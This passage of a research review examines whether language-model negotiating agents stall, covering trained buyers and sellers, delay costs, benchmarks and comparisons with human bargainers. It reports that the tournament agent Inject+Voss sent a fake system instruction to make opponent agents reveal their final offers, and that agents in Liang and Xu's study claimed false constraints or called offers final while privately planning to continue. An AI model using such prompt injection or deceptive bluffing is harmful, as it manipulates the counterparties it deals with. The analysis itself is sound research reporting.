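Liu and colleagues attribute the deadlock in iterations 12 to 20 to the buyer's opening offers, which were too low for the seller to take seriously and which the buyer could not yet defend. The recovery supports their explanation, since it began when the buyer raised its opening offer. The deadlock looks like stalling because the buyer kept pressing for a lower price while the talks dragged on, but if the extra rounds had won better terms often enough, the reward should have kept rising.

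Still, a failed tactic can be stalling if the buyer turned down a good price because it expected a better one. The published averages don't show how often that happened, but someone could find out by counting the cases in the transcripts where the buyer refused an asking price well within its budget.

The buyer would have had little indication from its reward that it was wasting value. A buyer that closes every deal and takes half the surplus earns 0.5 on average. One that closes five deals in eight and takes 80 percent of the surplus also earns 0.5, although three eighths of the possible gains are lost. This may be why the reward flattened during the deadlock instead of collapsing.

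The cologne negotiation shows stalling more clearly, this time by the fully trained buyer. The buyer opened at $10, and the seller answered that it couldn't go below $30. The buyer then offered $25, which it described in its private reasoning as "a strategic move to test their flexibility." The seller raised its demand to $35. The buyer offered $30, saying this was the most it could pay, although its budget was $56, and the seller accepted. The buyer had probably passed up a deal at $30 and then got the same price a round later.

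Trying for $25 was a reasonable gamble given how the buyer was rewarded. A price of $30 gave the buyer a gain of $26, and a price of $25 would have added $5. Because extra rounds were free, the attempt made sense as long as the seller was at least 5.2 times as likely to agree as to walk away. If waiting for the seller's answer had reduced the buyer's gain by a tenth, the buyer would have needed a 58 percent chance of success even with no risk of losing the deal.

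It is less clear whether the trained buyer generally prolonged its talks. Liu and colleagues say that negotiations grew longer in the last phase, as the buyer talked the seller down over several rounds. But the negotiations in which a deal was possible ended up taking fewer rounds than during the deadlock. Both can be true if talks became longer than in the third phase but stayed below the earlier peak. Either way, most of the improvement in price came without a return to the longest talks.

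### What a fixed seller leaves out

The seller in this experiment did not learn, so it could not discover that a buyer who claims to have reached its limit often has more money, or that holding out a little longer might bring a better offer. The buyer therefore learned how to bargain with one seller whose willingness to concede never changed.

Liu and colleagues tested the trained buyer with GPT-5.4 as the seller. It won better prices than GPT-5.4 did as a buyer against the same seller, and earned an average reward of 0.41, compared with 0.18 for GPT-5.4. But it closed only 75 percent of its deals, while GPT-5.4 closed 91 percent.

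They also instructed the original seller to refuse almost every offer. The trained buyer still reached a deal 40 percent of the time, compared with less than 7 percent for GPT-5.4. Training had therefore not simply made the buyer inflexible. But its average reward fell to 0.12, so it gained little from this seller.

A seller trained alongside the buyer might learn to resist its bluffs, but the rules would limit how much it could resist. In the sixth and last round, the seller can only accept or refuse the buyer's offer, because the buyer has no turn left to answer a counteroffer. A seller that cares only about that deal should accept any price above its cost. This gives the buyer a reason to wait for the last round, especially when waiting carries no penalty. Testing this would require training both sides and, ideally, changing who makes the final offer.

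### When training charges for delay

*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) included a small penalty for long negotiations. Tabacof and Joglekar trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4, from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, to negotiate as sellers over contracts with seven to ten terms, such as price and delivery. The buyers were GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini in training, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra in the tests. None of the buyers learned during the experiment.

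A seller's reward ranged from 0 for the worst possible contract to 1 for the best. If the two sides failed to agree within 12 rounds, the seller received −0.3. The first nine rounds carried no penalty, and each of the last three reduced the reward by about 0.017.

The penalty for failure discourages waiting even in the rounds with no length penalty. In a rescaled version of the earlier example, the offer is worth 0.50 and the seller has a 40 percent chance of gaining another 0.05 by waiting, for an expected gain of 0.02. If a failed negotiation had a reward of zero, the seller could accept a 4 percent risk of collapse. With a reward of −0.3 for failure, it should accept a risk of only 2.5 percent. In the last three rounds, the length penalty takes away most of the expected gain, so even a risk of half a percent makes waiting a mistake.

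Training did not generally slow these sellers down. Before training, between 3.7 and 20 percent of their deals closed in the eighth round or later. In most trained versions, that share ended up between 7.5 percentage points lower and 5 points higher. The more intensively trained versions of the two largest sellers named specific terms in their first message in 77 and nearly 100 percent of negotiations, up from 2 and 26 percent before training. Tabacof and Joglekar can't tell whether these openings caused the higher scores, but the sellers were able to improve their terms without dragging out the talks.

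The exception was a version of the smallest seller that Tabacof and Joglekar trained with update steps ten times the standard size. Its share of late deals rose by 13 points, and in the negotiations it failed to close, it kept making counteroffers without conceding. Its gains came mainly against GPT-5.6-Terra, which belongs to the same family as the training buyers. The seller may have learned to hold out in a way that worked only against familiar opponents. But it had also begun to include fragments of code in more than 90 percent of its messages, so its refusal to concede may have been another malfunction.

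Extra rounds can hurt an agent even if its reward doesn't penalize them. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), several of the researchers who trained the Qwen buyer trained a seller to negotiate with many buyers at once. The seller had too few messages to finish every conversation, so pressing one buyer for a higher price left fewer messages for learning about the others. Untrained models tended to focus on the highest early bid. The trained seller learned to probe for buyers with larger budgets, and it earned more than leading models without this training.

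Reinforcement learning can also make an agent less willing to hold out. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, two Qwen3 models first learned by imitating example negotiations. This roughly doubled their share of the surplus, but they closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent then restored the number of deals but eroded the gains in surplus. The paper describes the first stage as teaching the models to "hold out for good terms" and the second as teaching them to "close the deal." It attributes the change to a reward that did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a deal that lost money. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, rewarded every extra dollar saved and punished offers above the budget.

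### Language models in a war of attrition

In these price negotiations, an agent could make a new offer whenever it liked. Huh and Mohapatra (2025), in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, removed that choice by having two copies of Google's Gemma 3 12B play a war of attrition. In each round, a player could only continue or surrender. A player that outlasted its opponent won 5, but waiting reduced both players' payoffs by 2 for the first round, 1 for the second, 0.5 for the third and so on.

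These costs make staying attractive once the contest is under way. Even an endless contest would cost each player less than 4, which is below the value of the prize. After five rounds, the remaining rounds together would cost at most 0.125, so a player should continue if it sees even a 3 percent chance that its opponent will eventually give in. Maynard Smith's model has no such point, because each hour costs as much as the last.

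The models nevertheless tended to stop early. Without further training, a notable share of pairs surrendered at the same moment even though they could message each other, so both paid and neither won the prize. Many of these joint surrenders came late in the game, and the rules imposed one on any pair still playing at round 30. Some may therefore have been deadlocks in which neither player chose to yield.

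After fine-tuning, joint surrenders disappeared and more contests ended with one player giving in. This outcome avoids wasting the prize and is closer to the game's equilibria. Huh and Mohapatra saw a similar pattern in a second version, where the cost of waiting changed unpredictably, though the contests lasted longer.

Huh and Mohapatra trained language models toward known equilibrium strategies, using questions with correct answers, evaluations by another model, and comparisons between better and worse outcomes. Their results therefore don't show that language models discover attrition by themselves. An agent rewarded only for its own winnings might learn to hold out longer.

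The same models also struggled with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. As in a war of attrition, the outcome depends on who gives in, but each player chooses only once. Even after fine-tuning, the models did not reliably settle who would swerve by exchanging messages. The players consistently chose opposite moves only after Huh and Mohapatra also trained another model to add instructions to the players' prompts.

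### When both sides learn

Huh and Mohapatra also trained agents to play Matching Pennies, in which each player picks heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Two trained players earned about the same, but a player trained against a fixed opponent learned to exploit its predictable choices and earned significantly more. Liu and colleagues' buyer could also lose some of its advantage if the seller were able to adapt, although a price negotiation, unlike Matching Pennies, offers gains that both sides can share.

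Training language models against each other does not automatically make them skilled negotiators. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) used a game in which two players divide a set of objects that they value differently. Training against copies of themselves made the models' conversations less varied and didn't appear to teach them negotiation tactics. Those models are now old, so the result is weak evidence of what current ones could learn.

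A newer study, *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), has a model negotiate with a frozen copy of itself and updates the copy as training proceeds, so the opponent improves too. Talks that exceed the turn limit receive zero reward. But the agents represent different points of view and try to find an answer that respects both, rather than bargain over a price, so neither gains by wearing the other down.

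Chang's experiment comes closest to the missing test, because both sides learned and the cost of waiting varied. It used small networks, however, and the clearest results came from a game with only two possible offers. The training conditions in the main experiments differ in ways that should affect stalling:

| Study | Other side | Cost of another round | Result of no deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang | Fixed schedule or another learner | Varies with the discount factor | Usually −1 |
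| Liu and colleagues | Fixed language model | None within six rounds | 0 |
| Tabacof and Joglekar | Fixed language models | None for nine rounds, then about 0.017 | −0.3 |
| Huh and Mohapatra | Same model, also trained | 2, then half as much each round | Waiting costs only |

Stalling is most likely when the reward doesn't penalize delay, the opponent tends to yield and the talks rarely break down. Liu and colleagues' buyer was never penalized for delay. It lost deals when its offers became so low that the seller walked away, and recovered by moderating them. Chang's agents that faced a conceding opponent without discounting met all three conditions, and they learned to bargain until close to the deadline.

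A reward based only on price adds to the problem because it leaves out the principal's losses from delay. Suppose the pump maker trains its agent with Liu and colleagues' formula and allows it six weekly rounds. Each week without a deal leaves the assembly line short of valve housings, but the agent earns the same reward for a price of $75 in the sixth week as in the first. If it expects the foundry to keep negotiating, it has a reason to wait until the sixth week for $74.

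## Do language-model agents delay, and do they gain by it?

A firm that rents a general-purpose model can usually control only its instructions, so it needs to know whether the model stalls without being trained to. The main evidence comes from Liang and Xu's negotiations, published in July 2026. Their agents almost always reached a deal and almost always reached it late. It is much harder to tell whether anyone gained by waiting.

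### A supply contract with one secret

The seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer resells it for $60. They negotiate a single contract that sets the quantity and the total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. Demand has a standard deviation of 10 units in either case, and unsold units are worth nothing.

An extra unit costs $30 and brings in $60 if it sells, so it is worth making if it has at least an even chance of selling. The best order is therefore 80 units when demand is high and 40 when it is low. After allowing for unsold stock, the best contract creates a surplus of about $2,161 when demand is high and $961 when it is low. The agents take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Their prompts include the costs, the payoff formulas and both discount factors, but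 no suggested offers.

*Dynamic Bargaining in a Supply Chain with Asymmetric Demand Information* (Feng, Lai and Lu, 2015) works out how rational firms would play this game when the seller makes the first offer. The difficulty is that a buyer with high demand might pretend that demand is low. Suppose instead that the buyer makes the first offer and both discount factors are 0.9. By Rubinstein's formula, the buyer keeps 52.6 percent of the surplus, so an honest high-demand buyer orders 80 units and earns $1,137. If it pretended that demand was low, it would buy 40 units for $1,655, sell them all for $2,400 and earn only $745.

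An impatient high-demand buyer has more reason to pretend its demand is low. If its discount factor is 0.4 and the seller's is still 0.9, it earns $389 by pretending, compared with $338 by being honest. A buyer whose demand really is low then has to prove it by ordering about 38 units instead of 40. A high-demand buyer would lose too much by copying such a small order. The smaller order costs less than $4 of surplus and causes no delay.

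Some delay remains when the seller makes the first offer. Feng and colleagues find that the seller may settle first with the high-demand buyer, first with the low-demand buyer, or with both at once, depending on how patient the two firms are. With the values that Liang and Xu chose, only negotiations with the low-demand buyer need a second round. These are a quarter of all negotiations, so the benchmark average is 1.25 rounds.

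Liang and Xu had to derive the half of this benchmark in which the buyer opens, because Feng and colleagues covered only the other half. Liang and Xu show that their solution is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one. Rational agents could therefore finish in 1.25 rounds, but a longer negotiation isn't necessarily irrational.

### Nearly every deal closed, and most closed late

In the main runs, each of the nine models negotiated with a copy of itself 240 times. The runs covered both levels of demand, both orders of play and four combinations of discount factors.

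| Model | Average rounds | Surplus realized | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.40 | 84.6% | 39.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.43 | 94.0% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.68 | 98.2% | 37.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2.45 | 98.7% | 44.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 3.11 | 99.1% | 51.4% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 3.31 | 99.8% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.48 | 89.8% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.26 | 96.1% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 3.75 | 98.7% | 91.4% |

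Impasse was a minor problem. The agents reached a deal in 98.9 percent of the 2,160 negotiations, and GPT-4o-mini accounted for 22 of the 24 failures. GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max reached a deal in all 1,440 of their negotiations with one another. Before discounting, the agents realized 95.4 percent of the available surplus. Of the 4.6 percent they missed in the main runs, failed deals account for 1.1 points and loss-making contracts for 0.6. The rest comes mainly from orders that were too large or too small.

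Deals took 2.98 rounds on average, and every model's average was well above the benchmark. First offers almost never succeeded. When both discount factors were 0.9, three quarters of the negotiations should have closed in the first round, but only 8.5 percent did. GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-3-Pro each played 60 such negotiations against a copy of itself and never closed one in the first round.

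### What the missing third measures

Liang and Xu discount each side's profit for the rounds it waited, then divide the sum of the two by the surplus from the best possible contract signed in the first round. On this measure, which they call discounted efficiency, the agents score 66.2 percent, and the equilibrium benchmark, which includes a little delay, scores 96.4 percent. Without discounting, the agents' share of the available surplus is 95.4 percent.

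Discounted efficiency depends on who gets the surplus as well as on how long the talks last. Suppose the buyer's discount factor is 0.4, the seller's is 0.9, and they agree in the third round. The buyer's profit keeps 16 percent of its value and the seller's keeps 81 percent. If they split the surplus evenly, discounted efficiency is 48.5 percent. If the seller gets nine tenths of it, discounted efficiency is 74.5 percent with the same delay. Qwen3-Max scored 50.8 percent, the lowest of the nine. Its talks were the longest, but it also gave most of the surplus to the buyer, which was the less patient side in half of the settings.

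To separate the two effects, Liang and Xu also calculated the loss from the extra rounds alone. When both discount factors were 0.9, this loss was about 20 percent of the surplus.

Even that figure is the loss under the terms written in the prompt, not a firm's actual loss. If each round took a week and the deal lost a tenth of its value each week, the 1.73 rounds beyond the benchmark would reduce its value by about 17 percent. If rounds took a few seconds, the loss would be practically zero, and the firm might reasonably prefer an agent that takes four rounds to find a better contract.

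### Searching, or haggling over the price?

Across Liang and Xu's nine models, there is almost no correlation between the number of rounds a model took and the surplus it realized. Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen3-Max realized the same share of the surplus, but one took 2.45 rounds and the other 3.75. GPT-4o-mini took longer than Gemini-3-Pro and realized far less of it. Liang and Xu argue that models used the extra rounds to search for better contracts, and the averages for their three tiers of models support this, but the results for individual models do not.

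The sellers' generic opening offers of about 60 units can explain delay only in the half of the negotiations that a seller opened. When buyers opened, they proposed close to the best quantities, averaging 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low. Yet these negotiations took 2.97 rounds, compared with 2.99 when the seller opened, so generic openings were probably not the main cause of delay.

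Liang and Xu conclude that when the buyer opened, the agents spent the remaining time haggling over the price of a quantity they had largely settled. This looks more like stalling than a search for information, because the buyer's order had already revealed its demand and both sides knew the costs and discount factors. Each side had little left to learn except how far the other would give way.

A sentence in the prompts may have encouraged the haggling. Both agents read that the proposer gets a larger share of the surplus than the responder. An agent becomes the proposer by refusing an offer, so one that took the sentence at face value would refuse. In equilibrium, refusing gains nothing, because the first offer already gives the responder as much as it could expect from refusing. Liang and Xu did not test the prompts without that sentence.

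Another experiment suggests that part of the delay was poor calculation. Liang and Xu ran GPT-5.2 against itself with three settings for how much it reasons before each move:

| Reasoning effort | Rounds | Surplus before discounting | Surplus after discounting | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.95 | 97.2% | 70.7% | 41.4% |
| Medium | 2.68 | 98.2% | 76.9% | 37.9% |
| High | 2.53 | 97.7% | 78.5% | 36.5% |

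More reasoning made GPT-5.2's talks shorter without significantly changing the quality of the contract or the division of the surplus. The simplest explanation is that with less reasoning the agents made offers that the other side was sure to refuse. If the extra rounds had been a search for a better contract, cutting them should have reduced the surplus, and if they had been a skilful way to wear down the opponent, more reasoning should not have led the model to give them up. However, the evidence comes from one model playing itself, and raising reasoning effort from medium to high made no statistically significant difference. Even at high effort, the talks took twice as long as the benchmark.

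When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers and replies of accept or reject, the average length of the talks rose only slightly, to 3.15 rounds. GPT-5-mini slowed down the most, from 2.43 rounds to 3.63, so for this model messages seem to have helped the two sides settle.

### Signs that agents waited for more

The best evidence of deliberate waiting comes from an experiment that changed the seller's beliefs. In 1,620 negotiations between an impatient buyer and a patient seller, Liang and Xu varied the probability of high demand stated in the prompts but kept the actual mix of buyers the same.

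| Stated chance of high demand | Rounds | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.61 | 44.2% |
| 50% | 2.63 | 40.2% |
| 70% | 2.86 | 37.1% |

A seller that expects high demand has more to gain by refusing a low offer, and sellers told to expect high demand bargained for longer and got more. Poor guesses about quantity don't easily explain the delay. Sellers told to expect low demand should misjudge high-demand buyers just as often as sellers told to expect high demand misjudge low-demand buyers, yet only the sellers told to expect high demand took longer. The added delay was only a quarter of a round, however, and the Qwen models did not change how they divided the surplus. The agents also took fewer rounds when the prompts increased the loss from waiting, and more when the prompts left out discounting.

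Liang and Xu also looked for bluffs by having another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, compare what the agents told each other with their private reasoning. In 9.4 percent of 13,023 turns, it found that an agent had claimed a constraint that didn't exist. In only 0.7 percent, it found that an agent had called an offer final while privately planning to continue. This second bluff is the closest to the war of attrition, where a flexible bargainer imitates one that will never yield. Liang and Xu treat the labels as exploratory because no person checked them.

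Claude Haiku 4.5 also checked for buyers that misrepresented their demand. As expected, high-demand buyers did this more often. They pretended to have low demand in 13.8 percent of their turns on average, while low-demand buyers pretended to have high demand in 1.3 percent. But high-demand buyers pretended less often when they were impatient (9.2 percent) than when both sides were patient (17.8 percent), although the impatient buyer is the one that stands to gain. The agents seem to have responded to the advantage of hiding high demand, but not to the conditions that make it useful.

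### Did GPT-5.2 earn more by holding out?

Liang and Xu base their case for strategic delay on a comparison of two pairings. When GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini, bargaining lasted 0.43 rounds longer and the seller earned more than when GPT-5-mini sold to GPT-5.2.

Reversing the roles changes the buyer as well as the seller. To see what the seller contributed, we have to compare two sellers that faced the same buyer, which is possible because each model also negotiated with itself:

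| Seller | Buyer | Rounds | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 2.46 | $931 | $562 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 2.43 | $777 | $655 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 2.68 | $926 | $607 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 2.03 | $680 | $824 |

Selling to a GPT-5-mini buyer, GPT-5.2 earned $154 more than GPT-5-mini did in almost the same number of rounds, so the gain must have come from better offers or firmer replies. Nearly all of the 0.43-round difference comes from changing the buyer. With GPT-5-mini selling, GPT-5.2 got a better deal than GPT-5-mini did as the buyer, and the talks took 2.03 rounds instead of 2.43.

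Against a GPT-5.2 buyer, by contrast, the GPT-5.2 seller took 0.65 rounds longer to sell than the GPT-5-mini seller and earned $246 more. Holding out may have helped against this tougher opponent, but the two sellers also made different offers, and the figures don't separate the effect of the offers from that of waiting. The profits are also undiscounted, so they leave out what the delay cost the seller under the game's rules. To isolate the effect of waiting, an experimenter would have to keep both models and their offers the same and change only whether the seller refuses once more before accepting.

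### Longer talks and higher profits

The negotiations between the three strongest models allow the same kind of comparison. Each model sold to each of the others and to itself.

| Seller | Buyer | Rounds | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 2.68 | $926 | $607 |
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini-3-Pro | 3.80 | $711 | $845 |
| GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-Max | 4.13 | $616 | $918 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5.2 | 2.79 | $843 | $691 |
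| Gemini-3-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 3.31 | $721 | $836 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Qwen3-Max | 4.70 | $587 | $957 |
| Qwen3-Max | GPT-5.2 | 2.24 | $467 | $972 |
| Qwen3-Max | Gemini-3-Pro | 2.35 | $315 | $1,158 |
| Qwen3-Max | Qwen3-Max | 3.75 | $131 | $1,405 |

Buyers that negotiated longer earned higher profits. Against each of the three sellers, the GPT-5.2 buyer settled soonest and earned the least, while the Qwen3-Max buyer took longest and earned the most. Whether the extra profit was worth the wait depends on the discount factor. A rough calculation from average profits and negotiation lengths suggests that, against each seller, the Qwen3-Max buyer would still earn more than the GPT-5.2 buyer at a discount factor of 0.9, but less at 0.7.

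Sellers show a weaker version of the pattern. Qwen3-Max sold fastest to every buyer and always earned the least, but the slowest seller never earned the most. For example, Gemini-3-Pro took 4.70 rounds to sell to Qwen3-Max and earned $587, while GPT-5.2 took 4.13 and earned $616.

The models' bargaining habits could explain why long talks and high profits occur together, even if no one values delay for its own sake. Gemini-3-Pro's first offers claimed between 82 and 92 percent of the surplus. When Qwen3-Max was the seller, it tended to reply passively with its cost plus a margin. An extreme opening offer makes an immediate deal unlikely and pulls the eventual price toward the side that made it, so the same offer can both lengthen the talks and raise that side's profit. An agent would be stalling if it made extreme offers because it expected to be refused and to do better later, but not if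 it simply thought its offers were reasonable, and the profits look the same in both cases.

### What worked in a tournament

Liang and Xu gave every model the same plain instructions. In a much larger experiment, the international competition that MIT Sloan describes, the instructions varied because entrants wrote their own agents' prompts. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) analyzed those prompts in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. The version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026 covers 182,812 negotiations and 286 prompt writers.

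Walsh explains in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that entrants first practised by having their agents negotiate over a used lamp. In the tournament, every agent then negotiated with the others over the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. In the chair sale, whatever one side gains, the other loses. The rental contract and the job offer each cover several issues, so both sides can also gain by trading something they care little about for something they care about more.

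Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and separately for dominance (assertiveness and competitiveness), so a prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers independently rated some of the prompts as a check.

Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals and generally did better. Agents with more dominant prompts claimed more value in the deals they reached, but created less value jointly with the other side. Dominance had no significant effect on the chance of reaching a deal, although Walsh reports that aggressive agents were more likely to end in an impasse. Both can be true if coldness, rather than assertiveness, drove the other side away. Therapist 2.0, another of MIT Sloan's example agents, combined warmth and dominance. It was instructed to build rapport above all, then use everything it learned to get as much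 as possible out of the deal, and it did well at both.

Long conversations were strongly associated with impasse, and dominant agents tended to have longer ones. Dragging out a negotiation may destroy deals, but negotiations may also run long because they are going badly. Talks end as soon as someone accepts an offer, and otherwise continue until the agents run out of time or patience. Failed talks would therefore be longer even if delay did no harm.

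The results for warmth have a similar weakness. Nobody assigned warm or cold prompts at random, so the people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better prompts in other respects. The prompt for NegoMate, the overall winner, also required the agent to set a walk-away point. NegoMate reached agreement in 81 percent of its negotiations, among the highest rates in the tournament, and claimed more value than 93 percent of its rivals.

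Inject+Voss, the agent that claimed the most value, made holding out safe by tricking its opponent into revealing its final offer. It sent what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from the opponent's opening to its best and final one, and promised that it would not see the answers. It then met any offer worse than the final one with the question "how am I supposed to do that?" Knowing that offer, it didn't have to guess how long refusing was worthwhile, unlike the seller in the screening model. Its opponents rated the experience among the worst in the tournament.

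An 81 percent success rate is lower than any in Liang and Xu's experiment, where even GPT-4o-mini closed 91 percent of its deals. The instructions probably explain part of the difference, since many tournament entrants told their agents to be ruthless. Each side's alternatives to a deal may matter too. Jared Curhan, one of the tournament's organizers, suggests to Walsh that a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when treated badly. In Liang and Xu's game, both sides got nothing if they failed to agree, and their prompts gave them no reason to take offence.

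### What may change with newer models

The tournament took place in February 2025 and ran all its agents on a single model, to which OpenAI provided access. The success of prompt injection like Inject+Voss's depends heavily on how well a model resists it, so the result is weak evidence about current agents. The value of warmth could also change if newer models are better at separating tone from terms.

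Liang and Xu tested three generations of models but none from Anthropic, Meta or xAI. They expect other models also to reach efficient contracts, agree late and differ widely between providers, but with different shares and rankings. All nine models they tested agreed late, which is a good reason to expect some delay in others. The length of the delay is harder to predict. The strongest Google and Alibaba models took longer to agree than each company's oldest, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was faster than GPT-4o-mini. Delay also didn't consistently rise or fall with model size, since the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 took 4.28 rounds, the 32-billion version 3.26, and the much larger Qwen3-Max 3.75.

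The newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol calculated almost perfectly in Yao and colleagues' hold-up games. Such models might settle sooner if slow agreement comes mostly from poor calculation. These games couldn't test that, because one side made a final offer that the other could only accept or refuse.

How an agent does against a copy of itself doesn't show how it will do against a rival's model. As a buyer, Qwen3-Max captured 91 percent of the surplus against a copy of itself, but only 59 percent against GPT-5.2 and 61 percent against Gemini-3-Pro. Liang and Xu therefore advise firms to simulate the exact pairing of models, in the roles they will play, before letting an agent sign a deal.

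## Do agents stall more than people, or settle too soon?

Liang and Xu's agents took about three rounds per deal, when 1.25 would have been enough in theory. But a firm deciding whether to let software negotiate needs to compare agents with the people who would otherwise do the job, and people fall short of the theory too. In some experiments, agents instead settle too soon, taking the first acceptable offer without looking further.

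### How people haggle

The largest record of people bargaining comes from eBay. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018) covers 25 million negotiations over items listed in 2012 and 2013. The seller names a price and invites offers. When a buyer makes one, the seller can accept, refuse or make a counteroffer. Each side can make up to three offers, and each offer stays open for 48 hours.

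Sellers accepted the first offer in 33 percent of negotiations. About 12 percent reached a deal later, and the other 55 percent ended without one. NBER's *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining* puts immediate agreement at only 17 percent, which is hard to reconcile with these counts, because adding the later deals would bring the total to about 29 percent, well short of the 45 percent that ended in a deal.

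Some pairs may have had no price that suited both, so the 55 percent is not a rate of impasse. The same is true of the Walmart suppliers who signed nothing. The late deals also don't show how many people were stalling.

Some sellers do look stubborn. Among negotiations that ended with the seller's answer to a buyer's second offer, sellers who accepted had cut their price by about $13 on average, while those who refused had cut theirs by less than $6. The buyers who were refused had raised their offers by more than the buyers whose offers were accepted. In the study's 2020 published version, the researchers add that people tend to make and accept offers halfway between the last two, a habit that existing theories don't explain.

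Sellers of cheap items mostly accepted the first offer. Backus and colleagues see this as a sign that each offer takes a person some fixed amount of effort, which isn't worth it for a few dollars. Software removes most of that effort, so agents could haggle over things that people would simply have bought.

In the laboratory experiment by Embrey and colleagues, the people who imitated stubborn opponents also demanded too much too often, and they took longer to agree than Abreu and Gul's theory predicts. So taking longer than the equilibrium prediction is not unique to language models.

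### People and agents in the same games

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade colored chips in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each color. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other color. The players took turns proposing swaps, nine in all, and kept whatever value they gained.

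The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of GPT-4o agents, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents, and groups of a program written for this game. The program, which they call a Bayesian agent, keeps a list of the values its opponents might have and crosses off those that conflict with each acceptance or refusal. With three colors of chip, the groups did as follows:

| Players | Share of possible surplus | Proposer's gain per completed trade | Chips offered per chip requested |
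|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian program | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

The last two columns cover only trades that someone accepted. GPT-4o created about as much surplus as people did, but it did so by making generous offers that other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted. Looking back over each game, Qian and colleagues found that these agents often committed their chips early and then couldn't take a better trade. In their example, a player traded nine red chips for nine blue ones and gained $1.80. One turn later, someone offered ten blue for ten red, which would have gained the player $2.00, but the player had only one red chip left.

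Other players often refused the Bayesian program's proposals, and it still earned the most. The program used each refusal to narrow down what the others would accept, so its failed proposals were partly a search for better trades. It also had easy opponents, because it played only copies of itself, which accepted any trade that left them better off. A person might have turned down the same greedy offers out of resentment.

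Some of the generosity of these language models, which date from May 2024, was bad arithmetic rather than bargaining style. Their prompts included an instruction never to propose a trade that lost money, yet Gemini lost an average of 30 cents per completed proposal in the two-color game.

A study of a house sale had a similar result. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, took records of people bargaining over a house from an earlier experiment and had four small OpenAI models negotiate the same sale, each against itself, 100 times. The buyer could pay up to $235,000 and the seller could accept as little as $225,000.

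| Negotiators | Average turns | Median price |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.0 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.3 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | 5.8 | $226,300 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 6.2 | $228,500 |

The agents took about as many turns as people, so turn counts alone would not reveal the differences in how they bargained. People split the surplus evenly, while two of the models typically gave all of it to the buyer. Selling agents often revealed their lowest price early, against their instructions.

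Shah and colleagues also tried to measure when each side gave ground. They fitted an S-shaped curve to its offers,

y = d + b·tanh(ax − c),

where x is the turn, y the offer, b the size of the concessions and a their pace. The curve has two sharp bends, and most of the movement comes between them. Their rigidity index is the fraction of the talks that falls outside this stretch. Human buyers scored 0.64, so they made most of their concessions in about a third of the talks. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer, which Shah and colleagues interpret as giving in too easily.

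That interpretation is doubtful. As a buyer, GPT-4.1-mini centered its offers on $225,000 and typically bought at that price, the best it could get. The index depends on the pace of concessions and ignores their size, so a buyer that hardly raises its offers can score the same as one that concedes steadily. It is also hard to fit four numbers reliably to a handful of offers. The prices are better evidence, and they suggest that the sellers gave in.

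### Do people resist an AI opponent?

Both of those experiments matched people only with other people and agents only with other agents. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 participants in Osaka, most of them undergraduates, play a bargaining game against either each other or GPT-5.4, a much newer model.

Two players divide 100 points in at most three stages. The first player proposes in stages one and three, the second in stage two, and both get nothing if they never agree. Each further stage multiplies the first player's payoff by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4. Backward induction gives the theoretical outcome. In stage three the first player could keep all 100 points, so in stage two it would accept 60. That would leave the second player 40 points, worth 16 in stage one. The first player should therefore open by offering 16, and the second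 should accept.

Almost nobody offered so little. People offered an average of 41.7 points to another person and 38.2 to GPT-5.4. The model offered exactly 40 in 253 of the 260 rounds it opened.

| Opponent | Agreed at once | Agreed later | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 88.5% | 3.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.4% | 12.7% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4, with earnings that might go to a person | 90.8% | 9.2% | 0% |

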